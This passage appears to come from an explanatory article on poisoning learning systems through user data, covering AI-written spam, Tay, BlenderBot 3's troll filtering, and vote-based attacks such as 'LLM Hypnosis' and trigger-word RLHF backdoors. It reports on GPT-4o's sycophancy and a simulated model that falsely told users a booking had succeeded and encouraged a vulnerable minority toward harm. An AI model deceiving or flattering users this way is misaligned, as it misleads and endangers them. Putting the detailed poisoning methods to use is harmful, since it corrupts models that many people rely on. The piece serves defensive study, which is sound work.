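Reports can also hurt honest senders. Google advises bulk senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and to avoid reaching 0.3%, according to Leave Me Alone, an email-cleaning service. A shop that sends 100,000 messages a day to Gmail users would reach 0.3% with 300 reports. A competitor could cause this by subscribing with a few hundred accounts and reporting every message. Bursztein therefore advises against letting reports trigger a penalty without evidence that they are authentic.

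### Retraining on AI-written spam

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* that by April 2025, AI wrote at least 51% of the spam in a large collection from the security company Barracuda. The collection contained only malicious mail that Barracuda had detected, so the share among messages that got through could be quite different. In June 2026, Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group, accusing it of using Google's AI model Gemini to help build spam messages (Claims Journal, *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says*, 2026).

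Rewording alone can get a message past a filter. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) describes tests of Gmail's filter on 400 phishing emails and 400 harmless ones. The filter missed four of the original phishing emails, but 49 or 51, depending on the version, after a language model reworded them. Its overall accuracy fell only from about 98% to 92% because the harmless half of the test had not changed. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, missed four of the originals and 43 or 60 of the reworded emails.

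Three simple classifiers got better at detecting reworded phishing after the researchers added AI-written examples to their training data. Part of the gain may come from learning the style of language models, which wrote both the added examples and the test emails. Not all older detectors fail on AI-written phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites one, trained only on conventional phishing and harmless mail, that reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 AI-written phishing emails. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of warnings that are correct.

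AI-written spam could also affect retraining in a way that resembles the dictionary attack, though unintentionally. Barracuda's researchers found that AI-written spam is more formal and has fewer grammatical errors than human-written mail. If a filter trains on thousands of such messages as spam, it may begin to treat polite, correct prose as a sign of spam. Many honest people now use AI to write email too, so the filter would need many examples of their messages, labelled as ordinary mail, to avoid flagging them.

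Spammers can also produce many variants of one message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that attackers appear to send reworded copies to test which wording gets past defences. A provider that removes only exact duplicates before training would keep all of these copies, and one spammer's template could take up a large part of the training set. The provider could limit this by grouping messages by campaign and capping the size of each group, as long as it can recognise which messages are variants of each other.

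Providers also have to decide when to retrain. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) proposes a drift score for phishing detectors. The score compares a message's average distance from known phishing with its average distance from harmless examples, and takes the detector's confidence into account. The system records a message as abnormal if its drift is greater than expected for the class the detector gave it, and a large number of abnormal messages is a sign that it is time to retrain.

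Such a score measures how unfamiliar the mail is, and an attacker can send unfamiliar mail on purpose. An attacker who sent thousands of strange messages might both trigger the retraining and supply much of the data for it.

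## Tay and BlenderBot 3: chatbots that learned from the public

A chatbot that trains on its own conversations may start to talk like its hostile users, whereas a spam filter trains on hostile messages only to recognise them. Microsoft's Tay is the usual example, although there is little evidence that this happened to it. Meta's BlenderBot 3, released six years later, is less famous but much better documented.

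### Tay's first day

Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) reported that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit released Tay on 23 March 2016. Tay chatted on Twitter and was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Within a day Tay had denied the Holocaust and called for genocide, and Microsoft took it offline.

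Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised that Friday in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability the team had overlooked. Microsoft had some reason for confidence before the launch, because about 40 million people in China were already using its chatbot XiaoIce.

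### Did Tay learn anything?

The easiest way to make Tay say something was to tell it "repeat after me". Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, and many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated, according to Zeus News. A bot doesn't have to learn anything to do this. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2016), Gawker Media had got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet excerpts from *Mein Kampf*, and that bot was designed only to pass on messages from fans.

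Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* noted that users had dictated some of Tay's offensive tweets but not all of them. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied, without being told what to say, that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Microsoft had built Tay from public data and material written by its staff, so the reply may have come from something Tay had before the attack.

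The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) first argued that users had poisoned Tay, because their phrases had entered its language system and become reusable. It withdrew this claim in an update, after a search found no sign that Tay had later used the phrases without being told to. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that the abuse had nothing to do with learning. It cites posts by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, who traced the flaw to an open-source chatbot library called ALICE.

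The attack would count as data poisoning only if Tay stored what attackers wrote, or adjusted its parameters in response, and then used what it had stored or learned with other people. Microsoft could check this by comparing Tay's answers to harmless questions from uninvolved users before and after the attack. It has never published the logs, identified the vulnerability, or said whether Tay's parameters changed between launch and shutdown. In an earlier statement, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, Microsoft accused users of abusing Tay's "commenting skills". That sounds more like the repeat command than like learning, but it is too vague to settle the question.

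Tay's successor, Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shut down conversations about politics and religion, according to a retrospective in the AI Incident Database. Developers can restrict a bot's topics this way whether or not it learns from users.

### How BlenderBot 3 collected its data

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022. The chatbot could search the internet and remember facts about a user, and its largest version had 175 billion parameters. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite Tay in *BlenderBot 3* as a warning that some users will be hostile. They planned to train on the conversations in large batches rather than update the model while people were talking to it. An attacker therefore could not see within minutes whether an attack had worked, and Meta had time to filter the data.

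Only adults in the United States could use the site, and they could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs down, such as "nonsensical" or "rude".

Shuster and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages users had written. The crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages as poor and found 42% of those, or about 13% of the sample, rude or inappropriate. Users who had sent one unsafe message were also more likely than others to send another.

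This makes user-level filtering possible, which means deciding whether to trust an example by looking at everything the same user has sent. If all users sent hostile messages equally often, knowing who sent a message would not help.

### Seven kinds of user

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested user-level filtering in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a benchmark they named SafetyMix. A safety classifier with 128 million parameters, very small by today's standards, had to learn from labelled messages to tell safe ones from unsafe ones.

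The researchers simulated users by drawing on 30,000 real messages that crowdworkers had written for an earlier study. The crowdworkers wrote half of these as ordinary messages and half to fool a classifier. Messages in the second half, labeled "subtle" in the table, might be offensive without containing a swear word.

| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | All correct |
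| Troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Subtle, safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% chosen at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and subtle, safe and unsafe | All "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and subtle, safe and unsafe | All "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Subtle, all unsafe | All "safe" |

Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user, and half of the users were trolls of one type. If those trolls reversed 80% of their labels, about 40% of all the labels were wrong.

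### Removing messages or removing users

All of the filters start with cross-validation. The developer splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. The developer repeats this for every part, so each message gets a prediction from a model that could not have memorised that message's label.

**Per-example removal** deletes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. A variant keeps the message and reverses the label.

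With **per-user removal**, the developer measures how often each user's labels differ from the model's and deletes everything sent by users above a threshold. This also discards correct labels from trolls who lie only some of the time.

**The combined method** deletes the users above the threshold, then deletes individual messages from the remaining users if the model disagrees with their labels.

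The researchers also proposed a softer method, which gives each message *x* a trust score:

score = *α* × *f*(*x*) + (1 − *α*) × *g*(the user's other messages)

*f*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose. If the user marked a message "safe" and the model puts the chance that it is unsafe at 40%, *f* is 0.6. *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other messages. The developer chooses *α*, which sets how much the message itself counts, and removes messages that score below a cut-off.

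Suppose two people each submit "You people never learn" and mark it "safe". The model gives it an *f* of 0.6 in both cases. With *α* at 0.5, the result depends on what else they sent:

| | *f* for the user's other messages | *g* | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 |
| User B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 |

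With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer keeps A's message and removes B's. Per-example removal would keep both, because the model also gives "safe" the higher probability.

In this formula, setting *α* to 1 ignores the user's other messages. Ju and colleagues write that *α* = 0 does this, which contradicts the formula. Shuster and colleagues describe a slightly different score, the message's own score plus *α* times the sum of the user's other scores, and there *α* = 0 would ignore the other messages. But a sum favours people who write a lot, a problem the average avoids. A troll with 50 other messages scored at 0.2 would have a sum of 10, while an honest newcomer with four scored at 0.9 would have only 3.6.

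### What the filters achieved

The table shows the classifier's error rates, which weight mistakes on safe and unsafe test messages equally. "Perfect removal" means the researchers knew which examples were bad and deleted them all.

| Other half of the users | No filter | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers (no trolls) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
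| Trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Ordinary trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 31%, and the combined method lowered it to 12%. Even perfect removal of the trolls left it at 8%, because the classifier then had fewer examples to learn from.

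Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best, but this holds mainly for the combined method. Per-user removal alone did worse than per-example removal against ordinary, master and lazy trolls. The combined method found 83% of the bad examples from ordinary trolls, but 46% of what it deleted was good. Each training set had about 20 users, and the results are averages over five or ten runs, so differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance.

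### When the hostile user sounds polite

Every filter raised the error rate against gaslight trolls, who send only subtly unsafe messages and mark them all "safe". The rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the combined method.

Ju and colleagues suggest that the problem arose partly because nobody supplied correct labels for this kind of message. The helpers sent only ordinary ones. Suppose 10% of the helpers' messages were unsafe, as in the original collection. A training set would contain about 90 safe messages marked "safe", 10 unsafe ones marked "unsafe" and 100 unsafe ones marked "safe". More than half of the "safe" examples would be unsafe, and a model trained on them would tend to reproduce the trolls' labels.

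Such a model may also disagree with the helpers when they correctly mark something "unsafe", and a filter based on its predictions would then delete the examples the classifier most needs. The results for per-example removal fit this explanation, since it found only 12% of the trolls' examples, and 71% of the examples it deleted had honest labels.

Per-user removal had the highest error rate of all, at 38%, even though it deleted 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and no good ones. Ju and colleagues don't explain why. The cause may be the 24 other messages on which the developer in this procedure checks the classifier to decide when to stop training. Trolls had labelled some of those too, and the faulty model was supposed to correct their labels.

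The researchers tested the classifiers only on ordinary messages, so these figures measure how far the damage spread beyond the kind of message that caused it. The error rate on subtle messages may have been higher.

Scam logs can look much like a gaslight troll's data. The scammers in the CHATTERBOX conversations were mostly friendly, and a developer who stores a missed scam as "normal" gives hostile text a harmless label. User-level filtering, which also looks at the scammer's other messages, doesn't help if those are friendly as well.

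A more recent system that scores the trustworthiness of messages between AI agents has a similar weakness. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) reports that the method is most reliable when hostile messages contain obvious errors, poor logic or irrelevant content, and less reliable when they are well formed and resemble harmless ones. The paper argues that these subtler messages usually do little damage. That may be true of agents working on a shared task, but a polite request to send money to a new account can do serious damage.

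The missing information about a scam has to come from outside the conversation, for example from a victim's report. A chatbot developer can pay people to label some subtle messages correctly, then add some of those messages to the training data and keep the rest as a trusted test set, as spam engineers do. Testing on that set would show whether the filter had made things worse.

### The test on real conversations

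Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on 527 messages that BlenderBot 3's users had written in 81 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority decided whether it was a good response. The users had not labelled their own messages, so for *f* the researchers used an existing safety classifier's estimate that a message was safe.

For several values of *α*, the soft score found poor messages better than a score based on each message alone. This is useful evidence that real people's other messages help to identify bad ones. It is weaker evidence about poisoning, because the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the filtered data. Many of the poor messages were also just off topic or nonsensical, so the people who wrote them were not necessarily trolls.

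### Retraining BlenderBot 3

Meta later trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed 26% of the conversations as adversarial, meaning that the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. A small group of users who came through advertisements before the official launch were much less hostile. After the launch, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta's chief executive, so the share of trolls partly depends on how much attention a chatbot gets.

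Rude users did not necessarily vote dishonestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated 80.9% of the replies with a thumbs up as good, compared with 76.6% of those without a vote. In the other conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Votes from the hostile group were therefore informative, though less so than votes from other users. A developer who deletes every vote from people who swear at the bot may lose useful data.

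The researchers used 94,428 votes to train a reward model to classify replies as good or bad. Per-user removal raised its accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes raised this to 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers' labels, because annotators had also labelled the test examples. Still, using fewer but more careful labels seems to have improved accuracy much more than filtering the doubtful votes did.

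The training method also mattered. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot, training it to imitate users' messages lowered the quality of its replies, as judged by the reward model, from 82.9% to 79.0%. Imitating the bot's own past replies raised quality slightly, to 84.2%. The researchers reached 90.4% by having the reward model sort those past replies into good and bad, then using a method called Cringe loss, which trains the chatbot to imitate the good replies and, for each word of a bad reply, makes another likely word more probable in its place.

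This did not make the chatbot safer with hostile users. The researchers tried several additions, and the table shows the results in the most hostile conversations:

| Version with 3 billion parameters | Quality score | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Trained on good and bad replies | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus one stock reply to unsafe messages | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, with varied stock replies | 87.7% | 99.4% |
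| The same, with a penalty for using them in safe conversations | 90.4% | 99.6% |

The stock replies said that the subject seemed sensitive and suggested another. When the chatbot had only one such reply to imitate, it used it far too often, even in harmless conversations. The penalty fixed this. The safety figures may make the chatbot look somewhat safer than it was, because the same classifier judged the new replies and picked out the unsafe replies used in training.

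For the full version, the researchers also discarded well-rated replies from conversations with users who had produced unsafe examples, a form of user-level filtering. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. But this test used only conversations that a classifier considered safe, and the researchers did not train a full version without the filter, so the results don't measure how much the filter contributed to the improvement.

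### Why consistent trolls can be easier to correct

Cross-validation favors labels that agree with most of the data. If trolls outnumber honest users and all reverse their labels, the model learns the reversed labels and removes the honest ones. To address this, Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, borrowed rater-effects models from essay grading. These statistical models estimate each grader's habits, such as strictness, and correct the marks accordingly.

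Ilagan's method has several randomly chosen users label each message, then groups the messages using latent class analysis, which ignores their text. A program starts with rough estimates of which messages belong together and how each user tends to label each group, then improves the two estimates in turn until they stop changing. This produces two groups of messages and, for each user, the probability of marking a message from each group "safe".

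Suppose 30% of messages are unsafe. An honest user labels 95% of messages correctly, and four trolls reverse 95% of their labels. The honest user marks a message "unsafe" and all four trolls mark it "safe". A majority vote would accept it as safe. The model compares two possibilities:

- **The message is unsafe:** 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.23
- **The message is safe:** 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0000002

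The odds are about a million to one that the message is unsafe. The trolls' labels are nearly as useful as honest ones once the program reverses them. A user who picks labels at random is just as likely to choose "safe" whether the message is safe or unsafe, so the program learns nothing from that user's label.

In Ilagan's experiments, each of 200 messages received labels from five of 50 simulated users. The method inferred the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. When the same share of trolls mostly guessed, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes worse than a majority vote. This is unsurprising, because with 45 trolls among 50 users, about 58% of the messages would have no label from an honest user.

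The SafetyMix results are compatible with this. Lazy trolls did less damage there than trolls who reversed their labels, because random errors partly cancel out in training, whereas reversed labels all push the classifier in the wrong direction. But reversed labels are also consistent, so a rater-effects model has a pattern to correct. Ilagan did not test the two approaches against each other, because cross-validation required too much computing power.

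The method also has to identify which group of messages is safe, since the labels alone can't show which users are honest and which are trolls. Ilagan assumes the larger group is safe. This is reasonable for replies from a decent chatbot, but it could fail for a small batch or for messages collected mainly from attackers.

Assigning messages to users at random would take away a gaslight troll's main advantage, which is choosing what to label. One drawback is that users would have to read parts of other people's conversations, and each would label about 20 messages. Another is that the analysis can't use anyone who gives every message the same label. If 10% of messages are unsafe, about 12% of honest users with 20 messages would see only safe ones and label them all safe, so the developer would have to discard their work.

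A careful attacker could also label nearly every message honestly and lie only about those that mention one company. Ilagan's model estimates only two rates per user, one for each group of messages, so a few targeted lies would look like honest mistakes.

### User-level trust with current models

Researchers have continued to train chatbots on public conversations, but they mostly use a person's history to learn what that person likes. Two of BlenderBot 3's developers worked on *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the users' messages asked for another attempt and gave feedback, such as a request for more detail. The researchers had Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, rewrite its reply to address the feedback, then used preference tuning to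 make the rewrite more likely than the original.

This improved the model's score by only 2.5 points in a test based on real users' requests, but by about 23 points when a reward model filtered out bad rewrites. The filter scores the rewritten reply regardless of who asked for it, so it could miss a harmful request that leads to a well-written answer. Jin and colleagues also selected users with enough history and meaningful feedback, but did not test the method against people trying to corrupt it.

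They did find that data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten. Using more users should also help against poisoning. If every user contributes equally, one attacker supplies 10% of the data in a group of ten and less than 0.1% in the larger group. But an attacker with many accounts can undo that advantage, and a few poisoned examples may be enough anyway. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a single user's votes can plant false claims in a language model.

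Accounts that behave identically are fairly easy to spot. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested defences against fake participants that send harmful updates to a model hospitals train together. A defence called FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants who resemble one another, and it worked against identical fakes whatever their share of the participants. When each fake added its own random noise, the fakes looked less alike than the honest hospitals, and five of them gradually gained complete control of the shared model. Another defence, Krum, withstood the noisy fakes as long as they were a minority. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can choose the noise to suit it, so it makes sense to check who is taking part as well as what they send.

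Honest users can also look like trolls. *WildReward* (2026), which builds a reward model from users' reactions, reports that people often respond negatively when a chatbot correctly refuses a sensitive request. If a developer treats these reactions as labels of whether a reply was safe, many honest users will seem to be poor labelers.

Some disagreement also reflects real differences in judgement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, which changed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many answers in such data don't express a real preference. Their result also suggests that, in user-level filtering, the choice of whom to remove can change what the system learns to treat as harmful. A developer could check a sample of the removed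 users by hand to see whether they were careless, malicious or just in the minority.

Often a developer can't even check a rater's history. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that preference datasets don't reliably record which person gave which rating. Without at least a pseudonym for each rater, the developer has to judge every rating on its own.

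## Upvotes and downvotes: poisoning through user feedback

In experiments reported in *LLM Hypnosis*, one user's votes on a chatbot's answers changed what the model told everyone. The attack worked well in some tests and barely at all in others. These results challenge how companies have tended to view votes. They have treated them as low-risk training data because a user who can only approve or reject the model's answers seems to have little control over its training.

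### From a vote to a training example

When someone presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in ChatGPT, OpenAI can store the prompt, the answer and the vote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes a model on good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and popular with users. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on these votes.

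A developer can also train on people's judgements without a separate scoring step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. But Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that chatbot users usually see only one answer, so companies mostly collect votes on single answers.

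Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) works with single votes. *KTO* (2024) reports that the method matched or outperformed DPO at every model size tested, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Both methods compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model. For each answer, they calculate

*r* = log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model)

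In the version of KTO that *LLM Hypnosis* uses, training then tries to reduce the average of

loss = 1 − σ(*f* × *β* × (*r* − *z*))

*f* is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. *β* sets how strongly a change in *r* affects the loss. *z* is the average of *r* over the new model's own answers to the prompt. It corrects for general drift.

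Suppose *β* is 1, *z* is 0, and the reference model gives a certain answer 10% of the time. If this rises to 20%, *r* is log 2, or 0.69, and σ(*r*) is 0.67. For an answer with an upvote, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.33, so training makes the answer more likely. For an answer with a downvote, the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so training makes the answer less likely.

DPO applies the same idea to a pair of answers. Its loss falls as *r* for the preferred answer rises relative to *r* for the other. Neither formula depends on who voted or whether the answer is true.

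### How votes can plant a false claim

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* chooses only the prompts and the votes. The prompts get the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker upvotes the false statement when it appears and downvotes the true one.

The randomness matters because a vote can teach a model little about an answer it always gives. Suppose there are two possible answers and the false one has probability *p*. An upvote on the false answer pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, and the attacker gets the chance to cast that upvote in a share *p* of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

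*p* × (1 − *p*)

This is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when the false answer appears 1% or 99% of the time. Downvotes on the true answer follow the same formula.

The researchers checked that models vary their answers this way. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials. Of two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 gave it in 47% and Zephyr in 68%.

The attacker also needs training on these odd prompts to change how the model answers ordinary questions. To test this, the researchers trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from a public preference dataset, which represented feedback from honest users. They then asked the model ordinary questions, either with two options to choose from or with none.

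| What the attacker wanted | Poisoned examples | Kind of question | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal or other entity | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 65% (5% before) |
| Belief in fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 81% |
| Belief in fake financial news | 100 added to 10,000 clean | Two options | 73% (34% with no poisoned examples) |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 53% |
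| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented entities or fake news | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have noticed nothing.

Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 53% for insecure code is close to chance. The 65% for invented entities means the model still often chose the truth. But a rise from 5% to 65% is large, and the attacker achieved it with 200 votes.

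### Where the attack was weak

The invented facts and fake news mostly did not appear in answers to open questions, which are what most people ask a chatbot. When trained on smaller sets, with up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, the model went back to its usual answers. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of answers contained the false claim.

Preference tuning can teach a model a new fact. When the researchers put ordinary questions with false answers directly into the training data, which a user could not do, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. The attack seems to be weakest at carrying the falsehood over from contrived prompts to ordinary ones.

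Insecure code was the exception. The attacker wanted programs that skip a standard check on a website's identity when connecting to it, and the trained model wrote such programs in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, votes may work better for making a chatbot favour one product, or one careless way of writing code, than for making it present an imaginary animal as real.

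Poisoning had a much smaller effect with DPO. With the same 10% of examples poisoned, the paper reports 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones. It describes these effects as comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%. It is also unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase. If it is the final rate, the increase over the original 5% was only six percentage points.

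An independent experiment also found that poison in DPO data only partly affects open-ended answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned to make the models criticise AI when a certain topic came up. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with one model and 7% with the other.

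The paper suggests this happens because DPO rewards making one answer more likely relative to another. If a model gives the attacker's answer 0.1% of the time and the honest one 10% of the time, cutting the honest answer to 1% lowers DPO's loss as much as making the attacker's answer ten times as common. But the attacker's answer still appears only 0.1% of the time, and the model gives some third answer in place of the honest one.

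A separate reward model can also weaken an attack. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who preferred harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret word. Poisoning 0.5% of the labels, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the word was present. But the annotator had to corrupt about 5% of the labels for the backdoor to survive in the chatbot trained with that reward model. During the chatbot's training, the reward model scores new answers that the annotator can't choose or label.

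The *LLM Hypnosis* experiments used simulated votes and small open models, not a commercial training pipeline. Companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't see. OpenAI combines votes with other reward signals, which could reduce an attacker's influence.

### Do honest users dilute the attack?

Large chatbots have many more honest users than attackers, which is a strong defence if an attack depends on the share of votes that are poisoned. An attacker who needs 1% of the votes must cast about 100 in a set of 10,000, but a million in a set of 100 million.

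Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples can matter much more than their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

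The same was true of fine-tuning. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *LLM Hypnosis* found a similar pattern with votes, so 100 poisoned examples could have a large effect even among 10,000 clean ones.

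One likely reason is that most honest votes are about other topics. A hundred poisoned votes on a share index all push the model in the same direction, and honest votes on recipes and holiday plans don't counteract them. Rare words in SpamBayes were easy to corrupt for much the same reason.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a limit that fits this explanation. They study an attacker who reverses the labels in existing preference pairs, and show that for simple models trained with DPO,

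number of reversed labels ≥ *G*/(2*β*)

*G* measures how strongly the clean training data and the pull towards the reference model together oppose the attacker's target. An honest vote makes the attack harder only if it increases *G*. Thousands of votes on responses about the same share index might increase it, but as many votes on recipes probably would not.

The paper also cites earlier theory with a less worrying conclusion, that the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. The attacker in that theory wants to impose a whole policy, meaning a chosen pattern of answers to all prompts. Honest votes on any subject can interfere with that goal, which may explain why more honest data dilutes this kind of attack but not one that plants a single false claim.

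These results don't mean that 250 votes could corrupt any chatbot. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attackers wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the backdoors needed a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that companies normally add. *LLM Hypnosis* used at most about 10,000 clean examples, far fewer than a large provider could collect.

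A provider can also restore some of the dilution by training on a random sample of votes. If it uses 100,000 of 100 million, each vote has a one in a thousand chance of being selected, so an attacker must cast about 100,000 votes to get 100 into training. The sample has to be random because a provider that looks for unusual or informative votes may pick out the attacker's.

Clean examples can sometimes even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an obsolete nineteenth-century name. Afterwards, the model rarely sounded like someone from that period. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from users with other names, answered with current bird names. The model now answered Michael in a nineteenth-century manner 72% of the time, even on other subjects,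 and rarely did so with anyone else.

The model needed the clean examples to learn what set the poisoned ones apart. Without them, "Michael" appeared in every request, so the model had no reason to connect the old-fashioned answers with the name rather than with the task. The effect requires a trigger and clean examples of the same kind, and Clarke and colleagues showed it with example answers, not votes. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could find it harmless, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with ordinary data.

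### When honest votes mislead

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found it sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included a new reward signal based on users' votes. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it did not blame an attacker.

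Votes were probably not the only cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past chats, and believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The results of its automatic tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This test partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so it was likely to favour the same flattery that votes had encouraged in training. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded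 well.

Troll filters like those tested on BlenderBot 3's users would not have helped much here, because the many people who liked being flattered were presumably voting honestly.

Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that training on user votes can lead to worse behavior than flattery. They repeatedly trained a Llama model with KTO on votes from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and after several rounds of training the model often told them that the booking had succeeded.

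In another task, users told the model about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise this 2% from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In effect, training unintentionally created a backdoor triggered by a trait of vulnerable users.

Other language models played all the users in this study, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks in which harmful answers would earn good votes. The results show what training on such votes can do, but they don't measure how often real users vote this way.

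### Retraining every five hours

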